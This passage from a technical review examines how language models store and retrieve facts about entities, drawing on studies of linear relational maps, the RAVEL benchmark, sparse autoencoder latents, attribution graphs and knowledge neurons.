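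For the sport relation, the vector s came from layer 6 of 28. Applying the same method to the subject's embedding instead gave much lower faithfulness in every category of relation. The nearly linear part of the computation therefore starts after early layers have enriched the name, and a good fit does not show how they did so. The gender associated with a first name was an exception, as it was best read from the embedding itself.

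The maps also recover facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that contained a false statement twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by the beginning of the same sentence. The model's top answer was correct 2% of the time, while the linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the correct answer 54% of the time. So the subject's vector often still contains the true attribute when the prompt has led the model to output something else.

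### Why some relations fit better

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a much newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They argue that the spread depends less on the relation than on how strongly the subject's vector already favours the answer. To measure this, they computed Jacobians for the prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation, and recorded how highly the resulting readout ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In three of those, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and (by a tiny margin) Mistral 7B, applying the unembedding directly to the subject's vector predicted faithfulness better.

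Each linear map is the sum of a constant, which is the same for every subject, and a term that depends on the subject. In one experiment, they combined the constant from the "capital" map with the subject term from the "largest city" map for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The combined map gave the correct capital for 12 of them, as many as the original "capital" map, while the constant alone gave none.

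This closely resembles the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues described. For a country like Australia, the subject term would raise both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the constant would raise capitals in general. A good linear fit therefore may not show that W for "capital" picks out a separate "capital" slot in the country's vector. If the subject terms of two relations are interchangeable, the vector may only hold strong associations with both cities, with the relation supplying the rest. Twenty-two countries is a small sample, though a similar swap between an athlete's sport and playing position also preserved most answers.

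Some published scores are less meaningful than they look, because researchers usually check only the first token of the answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, OLMo's answer was just "University". More than half of the names in the father and mother relations share a first token with another name. A relation with few possible answers can also get a high score by elimination, even if the answer is not prominent in any subject's vector.

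When a person is obscure, the model may also retrieve facts about another entity. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblower". Rohweder and colleagues trace this to the law firm Thommessen, which is known for digital whistleblowing. Such a failure is evidence about how the model reads names, not about whether it represents occupations linearly.

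Linear maps also fit better when the subject and answer often occur together in the training text, according to a 2025 study by Merullo and others cited by Rohweder and colleagues. They also cite 2026 work by Valer and others in which linearity varied with the model, the layer and the phrasing. But phrasing made little difference in the few relations for which Hernandez and colleagues tried several prompts. For example, faithfulness for the sport relation stayed between 78% and 81%.

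### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Hernandez's causality score measures only whether an edit makes the model give the new answer. An edit that changed Michael Jordan's sport to baseball by replacing his representation with Babe Ruth's would pass. If "plays basketball" is a separate feature, it should be possible to change it without changing his nationality.

Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark to test this. A researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces part of the vector at the end of the city's name with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes the continent and nothing else, the model should answer "Asia". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score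 is the share in which the other attributes stay as they were. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would leave all the other attributes alone. Replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%.

The methods differ in how they choose which part to replace. One uses the subspace that a linear probe relies on. Another uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder that best predict the attribute. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace directly on replacements, so that swapping it changes the target attribute. Multi-task DAS also trains it to leave the others unchanged. On entities that the methods had not seen in training, the results in percent were:

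| Method | Disentangle, all entity types | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Probes and sparse autoencoders did no better than leaving the model alone. DAS changed a city's country 84% of the time but left the other attributes unchanged only 30% of the time. Multi-task DAS changed the country less often (66%) but left the other attributes unchanged 83% of the time. So the information that determines the country is partly separable from the other attributes, but ordinary methods do not separate it, and even a method trained to do so succeeds only some of the time.

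The 60.1% understates how well multi-task DAS works for factual attributes, because the average includes verbs. On unseen verbs, the method changed the past tense as intended about 1% of the time. On cities alone, it scored 73.4%.

Every supervised method failed to separate some pairs of attributes, in particular country from language and latitude from longitude. This isn't clearly evidence against the attribute claim. If a model infers a city's language partly from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. RAVEL would count that as a failure of isolation, but it could equally reflect how the model organises facts.

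The subspaces had between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, which is compatible with attributes being directions. "Country" has many possible values, and if "is in France" and "is in Japan" each have their own direction, a subspace for country needs enough dimensions for all of them. The test therefore measures whether country can be separated from language, not whether each particular country is a single direction.

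The separation improves with depth. For country, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and subspaces found in the earliest layers did not generalise to new cities. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that reuses RAVEL's questions about a city's country, continent and language, reports that these attributes can generally be located and separated, though results are weaker for Llama-3.

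### Sparse autoencoders on the same test

Huang and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders under rather unfavourable conditions. They trained theirs on 100,000 sentences per type of entity and chose latents by how well they predicted the attribute, not by their effect on the output. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public autoencoders and selected the latents by training on the interventions themselves. They used 40 cities with single-token names and only two attributes, country and continent. As a baseline, they applied the same selection method to individual coordinates of the residual stream.

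At layer 1, when the aim was to change the country but keep the continent, the plain coordinates scored 71% and DAS scored 94%. The four autoencoders scored 73%, 59%, 54% and 43%. At layer 5, the best autoencoder fell to 70%, slightly below the coordinates.

Part of this comes from poor reconstruction. One autoencoder reconstructed the layer-1 vectors so badly that the model lost nearly all its knowledge of the cities before any swaps were made. Poor reconstruction does not explain the results for the best autoencoder, which preserved 95% of that knowledge. Swapping its latents changed the country almost every time, but the model gave the right continent only 51% of the time.

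Chaudhary and Geiger take the 94% for DAS as proof that separate linear subspaces for country and continent exist. They trained and tested DAS on the same 40 cities, in a space with 768 dimensions, so the RAVEL results for unseen cities are better evidence.

Scores for sparse autoencoders have risen since. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests, includes a version of RAVEL that selects latents by their effect on the output. On this kind of test, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a score of 0.717 for one autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736. Huang and colleagues used a different model and selection method, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better autoencoders. *C²R* (2026) changes the training to reduce two known faults: feature splitting, where one feature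 is split across several latents, and feature absorption, where a narrower latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. Its RAVEL score stayed about the same, so these faults may not be the main obstacle.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar pattern in classification. In a study of 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's latents did not beat classifiers trained on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, and argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. If an autoencoder has no latent for an attribute, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

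### Attributes that need more than one direction

Some properties do not fit on a line. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in circles. If Monday is day 0, we can place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday and Sunday then have the same horizontal coordinate, so that direction alone does not distinguish them. Identifying the day requires both coordinates, and moving forward two days is a rotation.

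Any set of directions can be grouped into a multidimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes groups of separate features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for the first case and dog breeds for the second. Sports mostly fit the second case too, since few athletes play more than one. A circle representing the days of the week cannot be split in either way.

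To find such features, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, kept only one group's contribution to each activation, and looked at the shape of the resulting points. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them for arithmetic with days and months.

These circles represent dates that appear in the text, not dates that the model has retrieved for a person, so they don't establish whether Michael Jordan's month of birth becomes a point on a circle. But they show how a probe can mislead. With seven days on a circle, the dot product of Tuesday's vector with its own direction is 1, and with its neighbours' directions about 0.62. A linear classifier could therefore identify every day correctly, and "is Tuesday" would look like a feature with its own direction. Engels and colleagues still count the circles as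 linear in a looser sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, raise a different difficulty. Suppose an athlete was born in France and plays for Japan. A sum of a "France" direction and a "Japan" direction does not record which is which. The model could have a separate direction for every combination, such as "born in France". Or it could build each combination from two reusable vectors, f for the country and r for the role it plays, and store the sum of their products:

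h = Σ_i f_i r_iᵀ

Multiplying h by a vector u returns the right country if u has a dot product of 1 with the wanted role and 0 with the others. This step is linear, so a probe would succeed under either scheme. Zhang and McCoy show that such products approximate the way several language models represent simple subject-verb-object sentences, but they did not test stored facts. If the idea extends to stored facts, "born in France" would be readable as a direction without being one of the model's basic units.

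### Where the attribute claim stands

As of late 2026, the claim is well supported for attributes with a modest number of common values, such as an athlete's sport or a country's capital. Linear maps computed from the model's derivatives recover most of these values for new subjects, and edits based on the maps change the model's output. Linear methods mostly fail to recover a person's father or a company's chief executive, and nobody has yet separated the cases where the encoding is non-linear from those where the scoring or the name causes the failure. The stricter claim, that each attribute can be changed without disturbing the others, has only partial support. The best evidence for it comes from subspaces that researchers trained for that purpose.

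## Do sparse dictionaries find features for particular entities and facts?

Sparse autoencoders did not do especially well on RAVEL, but that benchmark only covers attributes that somebody chose in advance. A dictionary learns its latents without labels, so it could also contain one for Michael Jordan himself, or for something no researcher had in mind. Dictionaries are therefore a natural place to test the entity claim that "is Michael Jordan" is a feature separate from the facts about him.

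### What a dictionary could contain

When a model reads "Michael Jordan", several kinds of latent could become active at the end of the name:

- a name latent, for the token "Jordan" in any sense
- an entity latent, for Michael Jordan himself
- a group latent, for example for Chicago Bulls players of the 1990s
- an attribute latent, such as "plays basketball"
- a recognition latent, for any name that the model knows something about

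The boundary between a feature for one entity and a feature for a group is blurry. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for famous people, cities and countries. They also found the Golden Gate Bridge latent described in the first section. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments, so whether it stands for one entity or a group depends partly on how strong an activation has to be to count. A latent in a smaller dictionary responded to popular tourist attractions in general, including the Golden Gate Bridge.

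### Recognising a name

Recognition latents are the best studied of the five. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for them in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

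Next they recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of these models. They gave each latent a separation score:

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

A latent that is active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. To find latents for unknown entities, the researchers subtracted the known rate from the unknown rate instead. They wanted latents that worked for every type of entity, so they calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

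Some latents were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. In the smaller model, latents around layer 9 of 26 separated the two groups best. The best known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan", while the best unknown-entity latent was active on "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from a made-up *20 Angry Men*. The known and unknown labels are noisy, because a model can correctly guess a fact about someone absent from its training data, or have memorised facts that the questions did not cover. But on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-entity latents were active more often and the known-entity latents less often, as expected.

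To test whether these latents affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat versions of the models. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction d to the residual stream:

x_new = x + αd

They asked 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the 2-billion-parameter model already refused to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unsteered model refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but the steered model invented an answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

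The vector added in these interventions was very large, about twice as long as the residual stream vector. In one example, the unsteered model gave a made-up German birthplace for the basketball player Leo Barnhorst. At moderate steering strengths it declined to answer, but at α = 500, within the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player. A different test is more convincing because it adds no vector. Ferrando and colleagues changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

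### Knowing that, without knowing what

A latent that is active on both Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine" marks an entity the model has information about, but it cannot encode the fact that Jordan played basketball. So when steering with this latent makes the model answer a question about Wilson Brown, the content of the answer must come from somewhere else.

The latents seem to work partly by controlling access to an entity's stored attributes. In the standard account of recall, late attention heads read these attributes from the end of the entity's name. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) point out that a latent can change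 how much attention a position attracts without favouring any recognisable word.

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, found further evidence that some latents affect access to stored facts. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on question-answer pairs, and varied the share of answers that the models did not already know. The more unknown facts they included, the worse the models did on a separate test. Changing a single latent in the middle layer of the worst-performing models restored part of the lost performance. A comparison model fine-tuned only on known facts could also recall 72% to 87% of the recovered facts. One latent could hardly store so many unrelated facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

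*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a user's question activates a group of "can't answer" latents. A familiar name activates "known answer" latents, which suppress that group. The model therefore answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" latents for Batkin, the model made up a sport, such as chess.

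The mechanism can also fail without any steering. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

### Which entities get a latent?

A single recognition latent can cover thousands of entities, but a dictionary may have too few latents to give every entity its own. Templeton and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, though many were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest had about 12 million live latents.

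To check for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description was specific to that concept. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

The dictionaries nearly always had a latent for common concepts and nearly always lacked one for rare concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is about once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

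Sparse dictionaries can lack latents for facts that a model has learned, which seriously limits their use for studying memorised facts. For example, if an athlete's name appears once in 100 million tokens, it would appear 100,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data, often enough for a model to learn what sport the person plays. But the name is about eight times too rare for the largest dictionary, which would probably have no latent for it. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

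These frequencies come from the text used to train the dictionary, which closely resembled the model's own training data. The study therefore does not show whether rare concepts lack latents because they seldom appeared in the dictionary's training text or because the model represents them differently. A dictionary with no latent for an entity can still identify it through a combination of broader latents. For example, latents for "basketball", "Chicago" and "1990s" together greatly narrow the possibilities.

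*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers a mathematical reason to expect the frequency effect. In it, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sparse sum of a fixed set of true features. Number these features from most to least common, and let p_i be the share of inputs that contain feature i. For a dictionary with m latents, the total for all the features beyond the first m is

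T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …

They prove that, under certain conditions, any dictionary with close to the lowest possible error contains a good match for feature i whenever

p_i ≥ C·T(m)

for some constant C. If p_i falls in proportion to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. The condition then guarantees matches for about the √m most common features, ignoring constants, so guaranteeing ten times as many takes a dictionary a hundred times as large. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than this guarantee implies. The order is the same, though, with rare features last.

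### Is an entity latent an entity feature?

The training objective can produce a dictionary latent for Michael Jordan even if the model has no feature for him, so finding such a latent does not prove that the model has one.

Suppose a model represents Jordan only as the sum of five attribute directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A dictionary with one latent per attribute can reproduce this vector exactly by activating all five at 1, for a sparsity penalty of 5λ. A dictionary with a single latent that points along the sum can do the same with an activity of √5, for a penalty of about 2.24λ. Because the second penalty is lower, training favours an entity latent if the dictionary has room for one. This latent reduces the penalty only when the text mentions Jordan, which would by itself make entity latents more common for famous people.

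Steering would not reveal the difference, because adding the Jordan latent's direction adds all five attributes at once, so the model would produce text about Jordan either way. Better evidence would be a later component that responds when all five attributes are present but not when only most of them are, since this would show that the model itself treats the combination as a unit.

A related problem is feature splitting, where larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones. A latent for basketball players in a small dictionary might become latents for individual teams in a larger one, and for individual players in an even larger one. If this continued indefinitely, the dictionary's size would determine whether the model appeared to store attributes or people.

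Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that the splitting is temporary. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary. The largest dictionaries often contained both broad and narrow latents, such as one for music, one for jazz and one for John Coltrane. This gives some hope of finding both entity and attribute latents, but an embedding of a whole text may be organised differently from the residual stream at the end of a name.

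Their results also include a clear case of feature absorption. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent detected nearly all words beginning with "a". In a dictionary with 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent detected every word beginning with "ah" but only 24% of those beginning with "ab", because another latent had specialised in "ab". Still larger dictionaries again had a latent for "a" words in general. The drop in detection also disappeared when the researchers let more latents be active at once in the smaller dictionaries, so an overly strict sparsity setting may have been the main cause.

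Absorption could be particularly misleading for facts. If the Jordan latent's direction already includes basketball, activating a separate basketball latent would only add to the sparsity penalty. The basketball latent might then activate for most players but not for Jordan, and someone looking only at that latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not retrieved his sport.

### Would another dictionary contain the same latents?

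If latents correspond to real features of a model, two dictionaries trained on that model should largely agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They counted two latents as the same only if each was the other's best match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in both the direction it reads and the direction it writes.

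For Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching latents was:

| Type of sparse autoencoder | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active | 2% | 17% | 29% |

The smaller dictionaries still reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference. A dictionary can therefore preserve what the model computes while dividing it up differently, so good reconstruction is not evidence that any particular latent is real. In one loosely matched pair, the latent in the smaller dictionary responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

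This experiment varied the data. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found a similar problem when they changed only the random seed, the starting point for training. Dictionaries trained on the same data learned substantially different latents. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others that offers a milder interpretation. It found that the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in subspaces that recurred across seeds. That would mean the dictionaries find the same important subspaces but represent them with different directions.

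The difference from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's 70% may arise because they compared only the directions that latents write and studied a different kind of model. When they trained dictionaries on different datasets, between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions. Common features were more likely than rare ones to recur in their results. If the same holds for the residual stream, a latent for an obscure athlete is among the least likely to reappear in another dictionary. Anyone who makes a claim about such a latent should check that it reappears.

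### From Dallas to Austin

To study how one representation leads to the next, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs. They replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. They then ran a single prompt and kept the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values. Under these conditions, latents influence one another in a simple way. If latent A writes to the residual stream and latent B later reads from the same position, the strength of the edge between them is

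edge(A → B) = a_A (d_A · e_B)

where a_A is A's activity, d_A is the direction it writes and e_B is the direction that B reads. If the latents are at different positions, the calculation also includes what the attention heads do to d_A on the way.

The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while other latents responded to the word "capital" and promoted the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital latents led the model to answer "Austin". A weaker path also ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not rely entirely on the Texas latents.

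To check the graph, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas latents with that of California latents from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Latents for British Columbia gave "Victoria". The same mechanism for finding capitals therefore works for different regions, which would not happen if the model had memorised each question separately. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found very similar two-hop circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

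This is good evidence about how the model combines two facts, but weaker evidence about how it stores either one. The "Texas" in the graph is a group of latents the researchers assembled by hand, so it does not show that the model has a single feature for Texas. The model also still has to look up the link from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

### What an edge explains

To see what an edge says about a single fact, consider an entity latent for Michael Jordan and an attribute latent for basketball. (*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) depicts the completion of "Michael Jordan plays" as linked features of this kind, while noting that such graphs only approximate the model.) Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Jordan latent has an activity of 2 and that d_A · e_B is 0.6. The edge is then 1.2. If other latents contribute 0.8 and the basketball latent has a constant of −1,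 its activity is

ReLU(1.2 + 0.8 − 1) = 1

Without the Jordan latent, the total would be −0.2, so the basketball latent would be inactive. The edge therefore explains why the model represents basketball on this prompt. It also locates the association in the dot product d_A · e_B, which is the same for every prompt.

But one such edge per athlete is only a list of athletes and their sports, as with the transcoder for the messy network in the first section. An edge from a latent for a group, such as Chicago Bulls players, would explain more because many players could share it.

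Even this assumes that the transcoder is accurate. In practice, its output differs from that of the MLP it replaces, so researchers add an error term to make up the difference:

MLP(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + b + ε(x)

Here f_i(x) is the activity of latent i, b is a constant and ε(x) is the error term, which contains whatever the other terms miss. With ε(x) included, the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, but only because the researchers calculated ε(x) by subtraction. The error term has edges leading out but none leading in, so the graph does not show what produced the error.

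For rare facts, the error term may contain most of the answer. An obscure basketball player might have no latent of his own. Latents for American athletes might then contribute 0.4 to the basketball latent and the error term 1.6, producing the same activity of 1 as before. The graph would correctly lead to "basketball" but leave four-fifths of the input unexplained. The frequency results suggest that this should happen more often as facts become rarer.

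The errors are large in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues left them out, their best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are among the successes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million latents. On two prompts about capitals, the groups of latents it selected carried on average about 53% of the influence from prompt to answer, by a standard score. The rest passed through error terms or latents outside the groups.

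Attribution graphs have another gap because they hold attention patterns fixed. Ferrando's recognition latents work partly by changing how much attention a name receives. A graph can show what information a head moved from the end of Jordan's name, but not why the head attended to his name.

### Knowledge graphs made of latents

Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, tried to map a whole subject. They ran a Gemma model on a biology textbook and kept the latents distinctive of biology, using history and geology textbooks for comparison. Before filtering, a single sentence could activate thousands of latents, many of them for punctuation or formatting.

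They then connected the latents in two ways. One graph links latents that tend to be active in the same sentences, paragraphs or chapters. If C_ab is the number of passages in which both a and b are active, and C_aa and C_bb are the numbers for each latent separately, the strength of the link is

J_ab = C_ab / (C_aa + C_bb − C_ab)

For instance, if one latent is active in 40 sentences, another in 60 and both in 20, the link is 20/80, or 0.25. The other graph uses a transcoder to connect latents in layer 20 to latents in layer 21. An automated step then labels each link with a relation, based on sentences in which the link is strong.

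The graphs recovered much of the textbook's organisation into chapters and sections. But Winnicki and colleagues state that they are not extracting a graph of named entities or facts. The labels come from interpreting the evidence sentences, not from a relation found in the weights. A co-occurrence graph of sports articles would strongly link latents for Michael Jordan and basketball even if the model had never learned what sport he played, because the articles mention both.

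## Is there a neuron for each entity or fact?

A dictionary latent for Michael Jordan may exist only because of how a researcher trained the dictionary, whereas a neuron is part of the model. If one neuron responded to Jordan and nobody else, and the model relied on it to recall his sport, that would be strong evidence for the entity claim. Geva and colleagues' annotators found several patterns per neuron on average, so most neurons are probably not like this, but some could be. Researchers have reported neurons for whole facts, relations and entities.

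### Knowledge neurons

The idea that a handful of neurons express each fact comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. It has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they looked for the neurons at the position of the blank that help the model answer "Dublin".

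To score neuron i, they raised its activity from zero to its normal value w_i in small steps and added up the effect on the answer. If P(w) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activity is w, the score is

Attr(i) = w_i ∫₀¹ P′(αw_i) dα

This technique is called integrated gradients. When only one neuron changes, as in this formula, the integral equals P(w_i) − P(0), which is how much the probability falls when that neuron is switched off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15.

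A neuron can also score highly because it helps with the grammar or wording of a particular prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several paraphrases of each fact. They kept only the neurons that, in most of the paraphrases, scored more than a fifth of the highest score for that paraphrase. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

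The small number of neurons per fact is less informative than it looks, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five. Most of these neurons must also be shared between facts. The dataset had 27,738 facts, which would require about 114,600 neurons if each fact had its own 4.13. BERT has only 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers, so each would have to be used for about three facts on average.

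Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed it by less than 2%. But Dai and colleagues chose the fact's neurons using a score that already measures the effect of switching a neuron off, so the fall is largely to be expected.

A more independent test used new text from the web. The neurons' average activity was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned the subject and had the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned the subject but not the answer and had a random word blanked out. This still does not show that the neurons store the fact, because a neuron that only helps to output "Dublin" after other layers have retrieved it would also be more active when "Dublin" is the missing word.

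Finally, Dai and colleagues tried to change facts stored in the model. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of the fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### The same method finds neurons for grammar

If the method picks out stored facts, it should give different results for something that is not a fact about the world. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to grammar, using the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". In BERT, the method identified just two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. It identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. These grammar neurons were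 in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and their scores on the standard measures of concentration were in the same range.

Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

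Switching off the neurons also had little effect on the model's choice of word, changing which one it preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests by Yao and others in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A neuron can noticeably shift a word's probability while the rest of the network still determines the answer.

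Niu and colleagues go further and argue that MLP layers do not store knowledge at all, only "token expression patterns". Part of their evidence is that edits with ROME, the rank-one method described earlier, do not carry over to reversed or reworded statements, as changes in knowledge should. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After they edited it to say that a lawyer treats a toothache instead of a dentist, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

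The second failure is more damaging. Given the reversal curse, a failure to reverse an edit is weak evidence about whether MLPs store facts. It does show that what they store falls short of what philosophers usually mean by knowledge. But a fact here means only a stored association, and a one-way lookup table can store many associations.

### Routing neurons in GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It examines the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and picks out 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons that seem to regulate how the layer adjusts a prediction. Seven of them are active on most ordinary text. The layer raises the probability of the correct next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven is active, and lowers it by 2 points when all seven are.

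Balogh then applied Dai's scoring method to this layer with 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of each 20 belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored the capital of France should not also rank highly for the chemical symbol for gold, so Balogh concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it.

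Switching off the 20 neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 points on average. Dai and colleagues found the opposite. The result is also odd given the formula, because switching off a single neuron with a large positive score lowers that probability. It would make sense if the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or if the neurons interact strongly when switched off together. Balogh's interpretation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and that removing them makes the model more likely to give an answer that attention has already supplied.

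Another experiment fits this interpretation. Balogh added up the contributions of the layer's other neurons on 160 factual prompts to see which words they promoted. The correct answer was among the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly ones where few words could plausibly come next, such as "per second" after the speed of light in kilometres. For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd by this measure but fifth in the full model's prediction.

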